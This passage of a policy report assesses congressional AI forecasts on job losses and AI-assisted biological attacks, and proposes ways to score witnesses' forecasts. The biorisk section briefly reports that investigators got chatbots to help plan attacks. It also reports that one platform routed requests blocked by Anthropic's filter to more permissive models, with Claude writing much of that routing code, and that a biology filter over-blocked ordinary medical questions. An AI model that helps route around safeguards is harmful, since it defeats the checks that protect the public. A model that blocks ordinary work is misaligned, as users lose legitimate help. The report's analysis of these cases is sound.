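The two findings are compatible. Workers in their early twenties in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so they could have a much harder time without noticeably changing the national mix of occupations.

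### The job market in late 2026

US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, only slightly higher than when Blumenthal described his nightmare. But the rate fell that month because the labour force shrank, and people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year. With a labour force of roughly 170 million, counting that million as unemployed would raise the rate to about 4.6 per cent. That would still be far from mass unemployment, and some of the million will have retired.

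White-collar work looks weaker. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two research groups, estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its growth between 2005 and 2019. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say this is mostly because employers hired fewer people, rather than because they laid workers off.

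The size of the shortfall depends on the assumed trend. White-collar employment is about 31.9 million, compared with 33.4 million if it had kept growing at its pre-pandemic rate. A slowdown of about 0.7 percentage points a year, for any reason, would account for the whole gap.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 per cent lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. A newer Stanford study, from August 2026, estimated that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was about 19 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been (reported in Faisal, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*).

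Fortune (2026) cites experts who expect call-centre work to last, even though answering routine questions is one of the things chatbots do best. Some think AI will make the workers more productive and so lead to more hiring, while others think call centres will still need people because of AI's weaknesses.

Some of the work may also move abroad instead of disappearing. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that employers can trade labour across borders more easily when AI removes language barriers. These are expectations that only employment figures could confirm.

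### Attributed layoffs and an ordinary month

The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is a lot of people, but those 42 months also included tens of millions of ordinary layoffs. Using the 2025 total of 21.2 million to estimate a typical month, the share attributed to AI is

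$$\frac{208{,}000 / 42}{21{,}200{,}000 / 12} \approx \frac{4{,}950}{1{,}767{,}000} \approx 0.28\%$$

Employers attributed roughly one in every 360 layoffs to AI over three and a half years. US employers lay off or dismiss about 58,000 people on an average day, so the total attributed to AI in that period equals about three and a half days of layoffs and dismissals at the average rate.

The official figure includes every involuntary departure, such as a dismissal for poor work, while Goldman's includes only job cuts that a company announced and linked to AI. Small firms rarely announce layoffs.

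The monthly counts also vary widely around the average. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counted a record 38,579 announced job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026. That was about 40 per cent of all cuts announced that month, but only about 2 per cent of a typical month's actual layoffs. By October the count was 1,265, the lowest of the year. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that the layoff rate across the economy was 1 per cent that month, near historic lows.

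As of June 2026, Goldman's model estimated AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. That is more than twice the average monthly number of layoffs attributed to AI, which suggests that counting those layoffs misses more than half of the effect. Even if the drag had been that large in all 42 months, it would total about 460,000 jobs, less than a third of the white-collar shortfall. If Goldman's estimate is roughly right, something other than AI explains most of the shortfall.

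### Why attribution is hard

Higher interest rates are an obvious alternative explanation. The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. The share of jobs that were unfilled also peaked that month, at 7.5 per cent, then fell to 4 per cent by December 2025. AI chatbots can't have started that decline, though they may have prolonged it. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* still cites elevated interest rates and inflation as reasons for weak hiring in 2026.

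Companies, especially technology companies, had also hired heavily during the pandemic and later cut back. Many of those jobs were in software or marketing, the kinds of work AI affects most. A fall in software employment after 2022 is therefore consistent both with AI replacing programmers and with employers having hired too many of them in 2021.

Economists quoted in the Milwaukee Sun's *US job openings jump as layoffs fall in September* describe a "low-hire, low-fire" market and say the war with Iran has made employers hesitant to hire. When firms keep their existing staff but stop hiring, new graduates suffer most because they don't yet have jobs. Weak employment among young workers is therefore not by itself evidence of job losses from AI.

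The Stanford payroll study partly addresses this problem by comparing workers within the same firm. The comparison cancels out a hiring slowdown across every department, such as one caused by higher interest rates, but not a decision to cut junior programmers first because they were the easiest to do without.

Employers' own explanations for job cuts are unreliable and can overstate or understate AI's role. A chief executive who cuts jobs because sales are weak may credit AI to make the company sound modern and efficient, while one who is replacing staff with AI may say "restructuring" to avoid bad publicity. The fall in cuts attributed to AI from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October is a good reason to doubt these explanations, since AI models improved over those months. A few very large announcements could also have inflated the May figure.

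Some layoffs connected with AI don't involve AI doing anyone's work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that counts these layoffs, said in April 2026 that the money for the jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the workers. A company that cuts 500 jobs to pay for data centres can truthfully give AI as the reason even if no model does the work those employees did.

If AI were replacing many workers, firms should be producing as much with fewer people. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, points out that evidence of such productivity gains is scarce, and cites a report that people who use AI at work work 90 minutes more a day than those who don't. That comparison is weak evidence, because busy people may be more likely to use AI. Wilkins also reports that Goldman considered the effects limited to "a narrow set of industries and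 workers" in August, but by late October saw them in finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

The latest figures on job openings don't fit a simple story of AI replacing workers either. In October 2026, openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two of the fields most exposed to AI. One month of data is weak evidence, particularly because far fewer employers answer the survey than before the pandemic.

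### Verdicts on displacement, unemployment and better jobs

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 automates away some jobs (Altman) | Held |
| AI changes every job (Montgomery) | Not scoreable |
| AI causes unprecedented unemployment (Yampolskiy) | Open |
| New jobs will not make up for the old ones this time (Marcus) | Not scoreable |
| The new jobs are much better (Altman) | Not scoreable |

**Displacement in some occupations.** Altman's forecast came true if "some jobs" means individual positions. Employers' statements alone would be weak evidence, but the payroll studies support the same conclusion. This verdict is lenient because he was talking about GPT-4, and no labour data can separate its effect from that of later models. If he meant whole occupations, there is no sign yet that AI has eliminated one.

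Montgomery's claim about every job is harder to judge because she gave no date, and "change" could mean anything from using a new email tool to moving to a new profession. Only a quarter of US workplaces used AI by late 2026.

**Mass unemployment** had not happened by 6 December 2026. A reasonable threshold would be 10 per cent, roughly the peak after the 2008 financial crisis, and the actual rate was below 5 per cent. This report does not score Blumenthal's fear because he was not a witness. Yampolskiy's claim has until the end of 2030 to come true, if his dates applied to unemployment as well as to AI.

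Low unemployment in 2026 is only moderately reassuring. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the bank's finding that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns. If that pattern continues, the next recession will be a much better test of whether AI causes the feared job losses than the past three years have been. Displacing one worker in 11 would not mean 9 per cent unemployment, since many of those people would find other work, but the effect on unemployment would depend heavily on how quickly they found it.

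Altman gave no date for the better new jobs he forecast, so the forecast can't yet be proved wrong. Early evidence is discouraging for people who have to change jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers are taking about five weeks longer to find a job, and that those aged 35 and over are affected most. Young people may therefore have more trouble getting jobs exposed to AI, while older people have more trouble finding work after losing them.

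AI has also created work. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has risen 319,000 jobs above the wider construction trend since 2022. That is more than the number of layoffs attributed to AI, but the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished, and people laid off from work such as graphic design can't easily retrain as electricians.

Other new jobs may be missing from the figures. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* explains that standard statistics do not capture work created by new technologies well. Montgomery told senators that her job had not existed when she joined IBM, and that she led a team of AI governance specialists in roles the company had created as recently as three years earlier. To test Altman's forecast, researchers would need to know how many such jobs exist, what they pay and whether the people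 who lost the old jobs are getting them.

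## When a capability arrives and the harm does not

In several fields, including elections and cyberattacks, AI has gained abilities that witnesses warned about, but the worst of the damage has not followed. The gap between capability and harm is widest in biology. Models outscore virologists on written tests, but no biological attack carried out with AI's help was publicly known as of 6 December 2026.

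The absence of a predicted harm is weaker evidence than it seems for either conclusion people draw from it, that the warnings were wrong or that they prevented the harm.

### Five steps from ability to damage

A forecast of damage can fail at any of five steps. The table applies them to the third version of Amodei's biological claim, in which somebody carries out an attack.

| Step | What has to happen | Biology by December 2026 |
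|---|---|---|
| Ability | A model can supply the help that an attacker lacks | Expert-level written answers, but little proven help with laboratory work |
| Access | The attacker can get that help | Open-weight models are free to download, and safeguards on other models leak |
| Intent | Somebody wants to cause mass harm | At least one known plot involved a chatbot |
| Execution | The attacker makes and releases a working agent | No publicly known case with AI's help |
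| Failure of defences | Police don't stop the attack, and health services can't contain it | Indian police made arrests before an attack |

The probability of damage is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each judged assuming the earlier ones have happened. If a witness is certain about ability and gives each of the other four steps an even chance, which is far too high for biology, the probability of damage is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent.

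The steps also affect one another. A better model may help with execution as well as knowledge, and wider access makes it more likely that someone with access wants to do harm. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that access to information is only one part of the chain, and that researchers had no detailed account of how it raises the risk across the rest. It also concluded that the models then public added no meaningful risk beyond the internet. That conclusion is out of date because later models are more capable, but the lack of a detailed account of the later steps is still a problem.

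### Biological plots and suspicious research

The closest known case to an AI-assisted biological attack is a ricin plot in India. Ricin is a poison found in castor seeds and does not spread from person to person. In November 2025, police in Gujarat arrested three men, including a doctor from Hyderabad. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) describes an alleged plan, directed by a handler from an Islamic State affiliate, to poison water supplies, temple food and crowded markets. According to *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (Indago, 2025), the doctor followed the handler's detailed instructions and used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and sources.

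According to ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*, police said soon after the arrests that the doctor had begun making ricin, but they did not yet know how pure it was or how the men meant to use it. Alexe writes that investigators concluded the doctor had not managed to isolate the ricin. India's National Investigation Agency charged the three men in May 2026 (News On AIR, 2026).

AI's contribution to this plot looks small. The suspect was a trained doctor, he had a human adviser, and he could have found suppliers with a search engine. The plot might well have failed anyway. Alexe cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties, mainly because the perpetrators made crude, impure toxin.

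*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into similar requests by other users in the summer of 2025. Most were about poisons, and experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that it refers credible, real-world dangers to law enforcement. The questions are weak evidence of intent, since novelists and curious teenagers also ask about poisons, but the answers show that the safeguards sometimes failed. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that OpenAI had internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk that summer and lowered the rating in the autumn.

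In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. One involved a grant application for work to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants presented the work as civilian but planned to do it at a military institute. In another, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Both kinds of work can also lead to vaccines or early warning of a natural outbreak. Anthropic did not assert that any of the scientists meant harm, and said the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat.

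In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz reports that Andrew Weber, a former US defence official and outside reviewer, went further, calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone intended to weaponise the research. This more cautious description fits the published evidence better. Those involved were also working scientists with laboratories, whereas Amodei had mostly warned about people who lacked such expertise.

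The public record is thin partly because few organisations publish evidence of misuse. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to share evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. Companies also can't monitor how people use open-weight models, and a state weapons programme would try to keep its use of AI secret.

There is much more evidence that violent people use chatbots in general. In *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism identifies at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. That count covers violent plots of any kind. Meyer (2026), *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got help planning attacks from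 ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Intent and access are therefore both realistic, and execution is the step with the least evidence.

### What experts expected

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028. It also asked how their answers would change if AI reached certain abilities or if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards. The table gives the median expert's answers from the institute's paper, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*.

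| Scenario | Chance of an epidemic in a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. DNA screening means that companies selling synthetic genetic material check their customers and orders.

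Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. If the experts' conditional answers are right, the higher rate of 1.5 per cent now applies.

There are good reasons not to treat that figure as precise. People who were wrong by at least five years about the capability may also be wrong about its consequences. Most forecasters in a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after the laboratory trial with novices. The study counted any human-caused epidemic, with or without AI's help, so an epidemic would not by itself confirm the attack claim.

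### What three quiet years can show

Suppose one person believes the yearly risk is still 0.3 per cent and another believes AI has raised it to 1.5 per cent. If the risk is the same each year, the probabilities of three years without an epidemic are

$$(1-0.003)^3 \approx 0.991 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-0.015)^3 \approx 0.956$$

Both people should expect three quiet years. An observer who began with even odds between them should now give the higher estimate a probability of

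$$\frac{0.956}{0.956 + 0.991} \approx 0.49$$

Three quiet years therefore move the odds from 50–50 to about 49–51. Roughly 57 quiet years would be needed to make the lower estimate twice as likely as the higher one. The real shift is even smaller, because o3 matched the virologists only in April 2025, which leaves about 20 months in which to observe the higher rate.

An epidemic would be far more informative. It is five times as likely in a given year under the higher estimate, so seeing one would raise the probability of that estimate from 50 to about 83 per cent.

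Quiet years count heavily against bolder warnings. If a witness had put the yearly risk at 50 per cent, three quiet years would have a probability of only 12.5 per cent, and the observer, who began with even odds that the witness was right, would now put the chance at about 11 per cent. So "nothing has happened" is a good reply to someone who said an attack was probable, but not to someone who warned of a rare disaster.

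Silence can never support the warning, however, because the person who gave the higher risk always considered a quiet year slightly less likely.

### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

People who gave warnings can argue that the harm didn't happen because companies listened. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, and that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. But the testimony to Congress may have had little to do with those safeguards. Anthropic had already added some safeguards before Amodei testified, so the warning and the safeguards probably both came from the company's own research.

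Blocked attempts are better evidence if the person would otherwise have done harm and could not have got the same help elsewhere. The chikungunya case doesn't meet either condition. Anthropic's filter blocked the application, but nobody has established that the applicants wanted a weapon. Later, the platform they used sent such requests to other companies' more permissive models, and its developer had Claude write much of the routing code. The bird flu case is more encouraging because the filters kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

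The most useful comparison is with models that have few safeguards, because attackers should be succeeding with them if safeguards were the main thing preventing attacks. Open-weight models with expert-level biology scores have been available since August 2025, and no biological attack using one is publicly known. In the laboratory trial that summer, the companies switched off their filters and AI still did not help more novices finish the core tasks. Safeguards therefore probably prevented few novice attacks in 2025, when lack of skill, materials or intent was a bigger obstacle. They may matter more for the stronger models of 2026. Sixteen months without a known attack using open-weight models are also weak evidence, for the same reason that three quiet years are.

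Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 AI models, and a third of them gave answers it considered helpful to terrorists, according to ICCT. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five failed the safety test, presumably by a broader standard. Models differ enough that investigators could check whether plotters favour those with weak safeguards, if they recorded which model each arrested plotter had used.

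By the experts' own figures, there is only a small chance that safeguards have already prevented an epidemic. In their scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the chance of going three years with no epidemic is about 96.3 per cent without the extra safeguards and 98.8 per cent with them. Assuming the safeguards never cause an epidemic, about 97 per cent of the three-year periods that pass with safeguards and no epidemic would have had none anyway. Safeguards could still be well worth having at those odds, but a particular period with no epidemic does not prove that they worked.

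Without evidence of this kind, the prevented-harm argument can excuse any failed forecast, so no outcome would count against the witness. A witness could predict an attack every year for 20 years and, each year that none happened, claim that the warning had prevented it.

### Laws based on warnings that nothing can refute

Critics can reasonably argue that legislators should give less weight to a warning that could never be proved wrong. A witness who gives one has no reason to be careful, and a committee can't distinguish that person from a witness with real evidence. Acting on a false warning also has drawbacks. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, the system passed about 85 per cent fewer biology questions to a weaker model in the company's tests. Many of the questions caught by the old filter were about ordinary matters such as symptoms and laboratory results.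 The company still withheld Fable 5's help with virology, toxicology and molecular design, which medical researchers need.

The reply is that policy has to respond to expected loss, the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* separately estimates the risk of epidemics caused by a lone attacker. It assumes that AI lets an extra 10 per cent of science graduates make a pathogen as complex as influenza and also helps them plan attacks. The yearly probability of such an epidemic might then rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent, which the paper equates to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. These figures imply an average of roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Most years would have no such deaths, and a legislature that acted only after an attack would be acting too late.

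The expected-loss argument is stronger for biology, but only if the estimated probability of disaster is based on more than the warning itself. Otherwise a witness could justify any law by imagining a large enough disaster. Tests of models, trials with novices and records of plots can change the estimate before an attack occurs. A warning that names the steps leading to an attack can lose credibility if those steps don't appear, even if the disaster itself is too rare to test.

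### Scoring the two kinds of claim

A scorer should judge a capability claim only by what tests and trials show AI could do within the window. If they support the claim, it is scored "held" even if no attack occurred. An attack that succeeded without useful help from AI is no reason to change a "failed" score.

The verdict on a harm claim depends on what the witness committed to. If the witness predicted an attack by a certain date and none happened, the forecast failed. If the witness said only that there was a risk, the claim can't be scored after a quiet period. A stated probability gets a Brier score, but a single score is almost uninformative for rare events. After a year without an attack, a forecast of 1.5 per cent scores 0.000225 and one of 0.3 per cent scores 0.000009, and both look nearly perfect.

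Witnesses can claim that safeguards prevented a predicted harm only if they said in advance that the harm would occur without safeguards, as Amodei did in writing with his guardrails, and somebody has documented that the safeguards stopped attempts that would otherwise have gone ahead. Even then, the harm claim gets no verdict, rather than being marked "held", because its condition was not met.

By this rule, the popular claim that terrorists would carry out an AI-assisted biological attack by July 2026 was wrong, based on the public evidence, but Amodei never made that forecast.

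## Who checks forecasts given to legislatures

American law punishes witnesses who lie to Congress but not those who make honest forecasts that turn out wrong. Congressional committees have no routine for checking years later whether those forecasts were right. A few other institutions do review old forecasts, and committees could copy much of what they do.

### What the law punishes

Two federal criminal statutes cover false testimony to Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024), section 1001 applies to materially false statements in a committee's investigations and reviews, whether or not the witness took an oath. Section 1621, the general perjury statute, applies only under oath. Prosecutors use it for perjury before legislative bodies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's archived guide *Perjury*. Both offences carry up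 to five years in prison.

Under section 1001, prosecutors must show that the witness intended to deceive, and either knew the statement was false or deliberately avoided finding out. They must also show that the statement was material, meaning it could have influenced the committee, even if it influenced no one. Most AI forecasts would easily meet this test, since witnesses offered them as reasons to legislate.

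The knowledge requirement protects forecasters. Nobody testifying in 2023 could know what AI would do in 2026, so a witness could be badly wrong without lying. Doyle (2010), in *Perjury Under Federal Law*, quotes the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone's definition of perjury as swearing "wilfully, absolutely and falsely". A witness who says that AI "could" do something in three years does not meet the "absolutely" part of that definition.

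Prosecutors could still, in principle, charge a witness over a dishonest forecast. Suppose a chief executive tells senators that a dangerous AI ability is ten years away, after privately accepting an internal estimate of one year. The executive has lied about their own belief, regardless of when the ability arrives. But a prosecutor would have great difficulty proving the lie without the internal estimate.

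An oath can ensure only that a witness is sincere, as Sam Altman seems to have been at the U.S. Senate hearing of 16 May 2023. Gary Marcus, who was sitting next to him, told senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically", according to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*.

UK law has the same gap. The House of Commons can treat deliberately misleading a committee as contempt, but not making an honest forecast that turns out to be wrong.

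### What committees ask afterwards

In 2021 the House of Representatives widened "Truth in Testimony", its disclosure rule for private witnesses. Besides grants and contracts, the rule now covers roles such as director or officer of an organisation with an interest in the hearing's subject. It does not require witnesses to disclose how their earlier forecasts turned out. The Senate, which held seven of the nine main hearings, has no equivalent rule for the whole chamber. Hendrix records that Altman's lack of equity in OpenAI came up at a Senate hearing because Senator John Kennedy happened to remark that Altman must make a lot of money.

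Senators can also send written questions after a hearing, known as questions for the record. Altman (2023) replied to his in *Questions for the Record* on 22 June, 37 days after he testified. Kennedy had asked for a list of the tests that a model must pass before release. Senator Dick Durbin had quoted Altman's call for "a new framework" on liability and asked what it should contain. Senators can therefore already use this procedure to ask for detail about a vague remark, but Kennedy, Durbin and Senator Thom Tillis did not ask for a date or a probability in their questions.

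When Blumenthal asked at the hearing how soon more advanced kinds of AI would be practical, Marcus said that much greater self-improvement could happen in two years or in 20. A written question asking how likely he thought each date was, and what would count as self-improvement, would have turned his answer into a forecast that someone could score.

Questions for the record arrive within weeks of a hearing, far too early to check a three-year forecast. UK committees have a longer process for following up on their recommendations. The government normally replies to a select committee's report within two months, saying which recommendations it accepts. In December 2020 the House of Lords Liaison Committee went further and published a follow-up to a 2018 inquiry into AI. The follow-up examined what the government had done since the inquiry but did not score the witnesses' forecasts.

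No committee in either country appears to have published scores for its AI witnesses, but individual legislators do quote old testimony. In a 2024 letter to Altman, Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, cited his statement that it was "vital" for AI companies to meet safety requirements, including testing before release. That was a recommendation rather than a forecast, so they were checking his consistency.

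Journalists also compared Altman's earlier and later positions when he returned to the Senate in May 2025. Fortune (2025) recalled that in 2023 he had proposed a federal agency to license and audit powerful models, and Tech Policy Press described his change of tone as he and other executives urged a hands-off approach. A change of position is much easier to check than a forecast, because the journalist only has to compare two transcripts.

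### Altman on GPT-5 and advertising

Two of Altman's sworn statements from May 2023 look like forecasts, but most of what he said concerned OpenAI's situation on the day.

Senator Hawley asked Altman whether he would pause AI development for six months. Altman replied that OpenAI was not training what would become GPT-5, and added, "We don't have plans to do it in the next 6 months." The first statement was about what OpenAI was doing at the time. The second was about its intentions, so OpenAI's internal documents from May 2023 would be better evidence of whether it was true than later events. Having no plans to do something is also weaker than planning not to do it, and much weaker than promising not to. OpenAI could have made new plans the next day without making his testimony false.

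If the statement is read as a forecast, its six-month window closed on 16 November 2023. Three days earlier, the Financial Times published an interview in which Altman said that OpenAI was working on GPT-5. This does not contradict the statement, because work on a model can begin long before the main training run. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had recently begun training its next frontier model, which it did not name, and it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The public evidence does not show that training started within the six months, so the statement probably held even as a forecast.

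The advertising statement depends on one word. Hawley had asked about AI systems that learn what grabs each person's attention, and Altman answered that OpenAI was not trying to build profiles of its users. The rush transcript and the official record differ on what he said about advertising:

| Occasion | Wording | What it commits him to |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to Hawley, rush transcript | "wouldn't have an ad-based business model" | Possibly a forecast |
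| Answer to Hawley, official record | "don't have an ad-based business model" | A fact about May 2023 |
| Answer to Senator Cory Booker | "I wouldn't say never" | Leaves the future open |
| Written answers, June 2023 | "We do not sell ads" | A fact about June 2023 |

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and it began the tests in the United States on 9 February. Anyone relying only on the rush transcript could mark Altman's statement "failed". The official wording contains no forecast, only a statement that was true when he made it. Only the recording can show which version is right.

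Altman's answer to Booker makes the stricter reading unfair. He said he liked charging subscriptions, but that there might be people OpenAI wanted to serve for whom "no other model" worked. The 2026 ad tests covered users on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, which fits that exception quite well. In his written testimony, Altman made the narrower claim that OpenAI did not use people's data to build profiles for advertising. A company could make that claim and still show ads.

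### How the Congressional Budget Office scores itself

The best precedent is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the agency within Congress that supplies nonpartisan economic and budget estimates. It regularly publishes reviews of its forecasting record going back to the 1970s.

CBO's forecasts are easy to score because each one gives a number for a defined quantity over a defined period, such as average economic growth over the next two years. Once the official statistics are available, CBO subtracts the actual figure $a$ from the forecast $f$. It averages these errors to see whether it has been too optimistic or too pessimistic overall. It also calculates the root mean square error, which measures the typical size of a miss across $n$ forecasts:

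$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - a_i)^2}$$

Average error and root mean square error are both needed. If the Congressional Budget Office forecasts growth one percentage point too high one year and one point too low the next, its average error is zero but its root mean square error is one point.

CBO then compares its record with the White House's forecasts and with an average of private forecasts. This matters because a large error reflects less badly on a forecaster if everyone missed the same recession. A witness's AI forecasts could likewise be compared with what surveyed researchers and contest forecasters expected at the time. A witness who underestimated AI in 2022 along with nearly all the superforecasters would deserve less blame than one who ignored a widely shared expectation.

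CBO also has a way to handle conditional forecasts. Its budget projections assume that current law stays in place, so when it reviews them it removes the estimated effect of laws passed afterwards. Amodei's clause about guardrails raises a similar problem, but while CBO has cost estimates for most major laws, nobody publishes a reliable estimate of how much a particular AI safeguard has reduced the risk of an attack.

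### Intelligence tournaments and old science writers

IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament on world events from 2011 to 2015. The organisers wrote each question with a deadline and a resolution criterion before anyone knew the answer. Participants gave probabilities, which they could update as news came in, and the organisers used Brier scores to measure their accuracy. A team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won, and its best volunteers were the first to be called superforecasters.

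A committee could easily write questions this way, but it could not collect as many forecasts from each person as the tournament did. Participants could answer dozens of questions a year, while a witness might make three forecasts in an afternoon and never testify again.

In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research scored the predictions of the writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. These predictions look more like testimony, since the writers did not make them to be scored. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether anyone could usefully forecast decades ahead.

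Arb collected the three men's non-fiction and left out their novels, since a character's remark about the year 2000 isn't a prediction by the author. It searched the texts for claims about the future and recorded each one separately. Researchers then judged whether each claim had come true, setting aside those too ambiguous to judge. They also rated how hard each prediction had been when the author made it, on a scale from already widely known to prescient.

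Of the predictions that Arb could mark right or wrong, Asimov got 23 of 52 right (44 per cent), Clarke 129 of 277 (47 per cent) and Heinlein 19 of 60 (32 per cent). The difficulty ratings are needed to interpret these figures, because an author can score well by predicting what everyone already expects. Witnesses can do this too. Montgomery's claim that AI would change every job took far less foresight than a claim about what a model could do by a given date.

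Arb's researchers had the same hindsight problem as anyone scoring old testimony, but they published the individual predictions and verdicts for readers to dispute.

### Automating the work with language models

At least one developer has begun automating parts of Arb's method with language models and reported promising preliminary results. The developer aims to produce reports on individual thinkers and a ranking of many of them. One potential user objected that nobody should cite the results to a policymaker if developers chose people already famous for good or bad predictions, and suggested choosing people more or less at random. Scoring hearings partly avoids this problem because a program can include every witness on a committee's list, although the committee did not choose those witnesses at random.

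A program could extract candidate forecasts from hundreds of transcripts and draft a window and criterion for each, but it would inherit any errors in the text. In Hendrix's rush transcript, Altman's whole answer about GPT-5 appears under Senator Hawley's name, so a program searching for Altman's statements would miss it. A wrong verb can also turn a fact into a forecast, as in the advertising answer.

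Using a program to judge outcomes is riskier than using it to find statements. If a program gave the right verdict 95 per cent of the time, a witness with ten forecasts would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one wrong verdict (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). That risk may be acceptable in research on hundreds of people, but it is too high for an official page about a named person. Staff should check every verdict against its evidence. They should also read some of the passages the program skipped, because checking the verdicts won't reveal forecasts it missed.

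### Four changes that committees could make

The four changes below have been applied only elsewhere or to things other than witnesses' forecasts. In 2017, Tetlock, Mellers and the policy analyst J. Peter Scoblic came closest to a direct proposal when they argued in the journal Science for using tournaments to bring numerical forecasts into policy debates.

| Change | Who has proposed or done something similar | Where it applies now |
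|---|---|---|
| A probability and a date in written testimony | Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic; US intelligence agencies, with their probability scale | Tournaments and intelligence reports |
| A public register of forecasts | Medical researchers, who register clinical trials before the results are known | Clinical trials |
| A follow-up question when the window closes | The Lords Liaison Committee, in its 2020 follow-up on AI | Government action on recommendations |
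| A review by a support agency | The Congressional Budget Office | CBO's own forecasts |

The changes would work best together. A witness making a forecast would put the event, threshold, deadline, probability and any condition in the written statement. Committee staff would agree on a resolution criterion with the witness before the hearing and enter the forecast and criterion in the register, with a link to the recording. After the deadline, the clerk would ask the witness what had happened and publish the answer beside the agency's verdict.

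The register would have made Amodei's biological forecast easier to check by replacing "substantial risk" with a number and adding a list of the "missing pieces". He could have given the list to officials with security clearance, who could have tested current models against it in July 2026 and published only the verdict.

The Congressional Budget Office has the right habits for checking forecasts but little expertise in AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would be a more natural choice because it has a technology assessment team and already tracks whether agencies carry out its recommendations. In the UK, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology could do the same job.

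### Would witnesses still make forecasts?

The most serious objection to scoring forecasts is that witnesses would protect themselves by hedging more or refusing to appear. A lawyer might well tell a chief executive to avoid numbers, even though an honest forecast that turns out wrong is not a crime. Committees could then hear even more vague statements like "AI may transform many industries".

Asking witnesses for a number makes hedging easier to see, though it can't prevent it. If a witness answers 50 per cent to every question, senators can tell that the witness claims no special insight. "I don't know" should also be an acceptable answer. Michael Cohen told MPs that he had no idea when AI would surpass people at nearly everything, which was more useful than an invented date.

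A mandatory register would probably deter independent academics more than company executives. Executives have strong reasons to attend hearings on laws that affect them, but an academic with no money at stake might decide that a permanent public scorecard isn't worth the trouble. The register should therefore be voluntary at first. Senators could still ask why a witness who was certain enough to recommend a new law would not give a probability.

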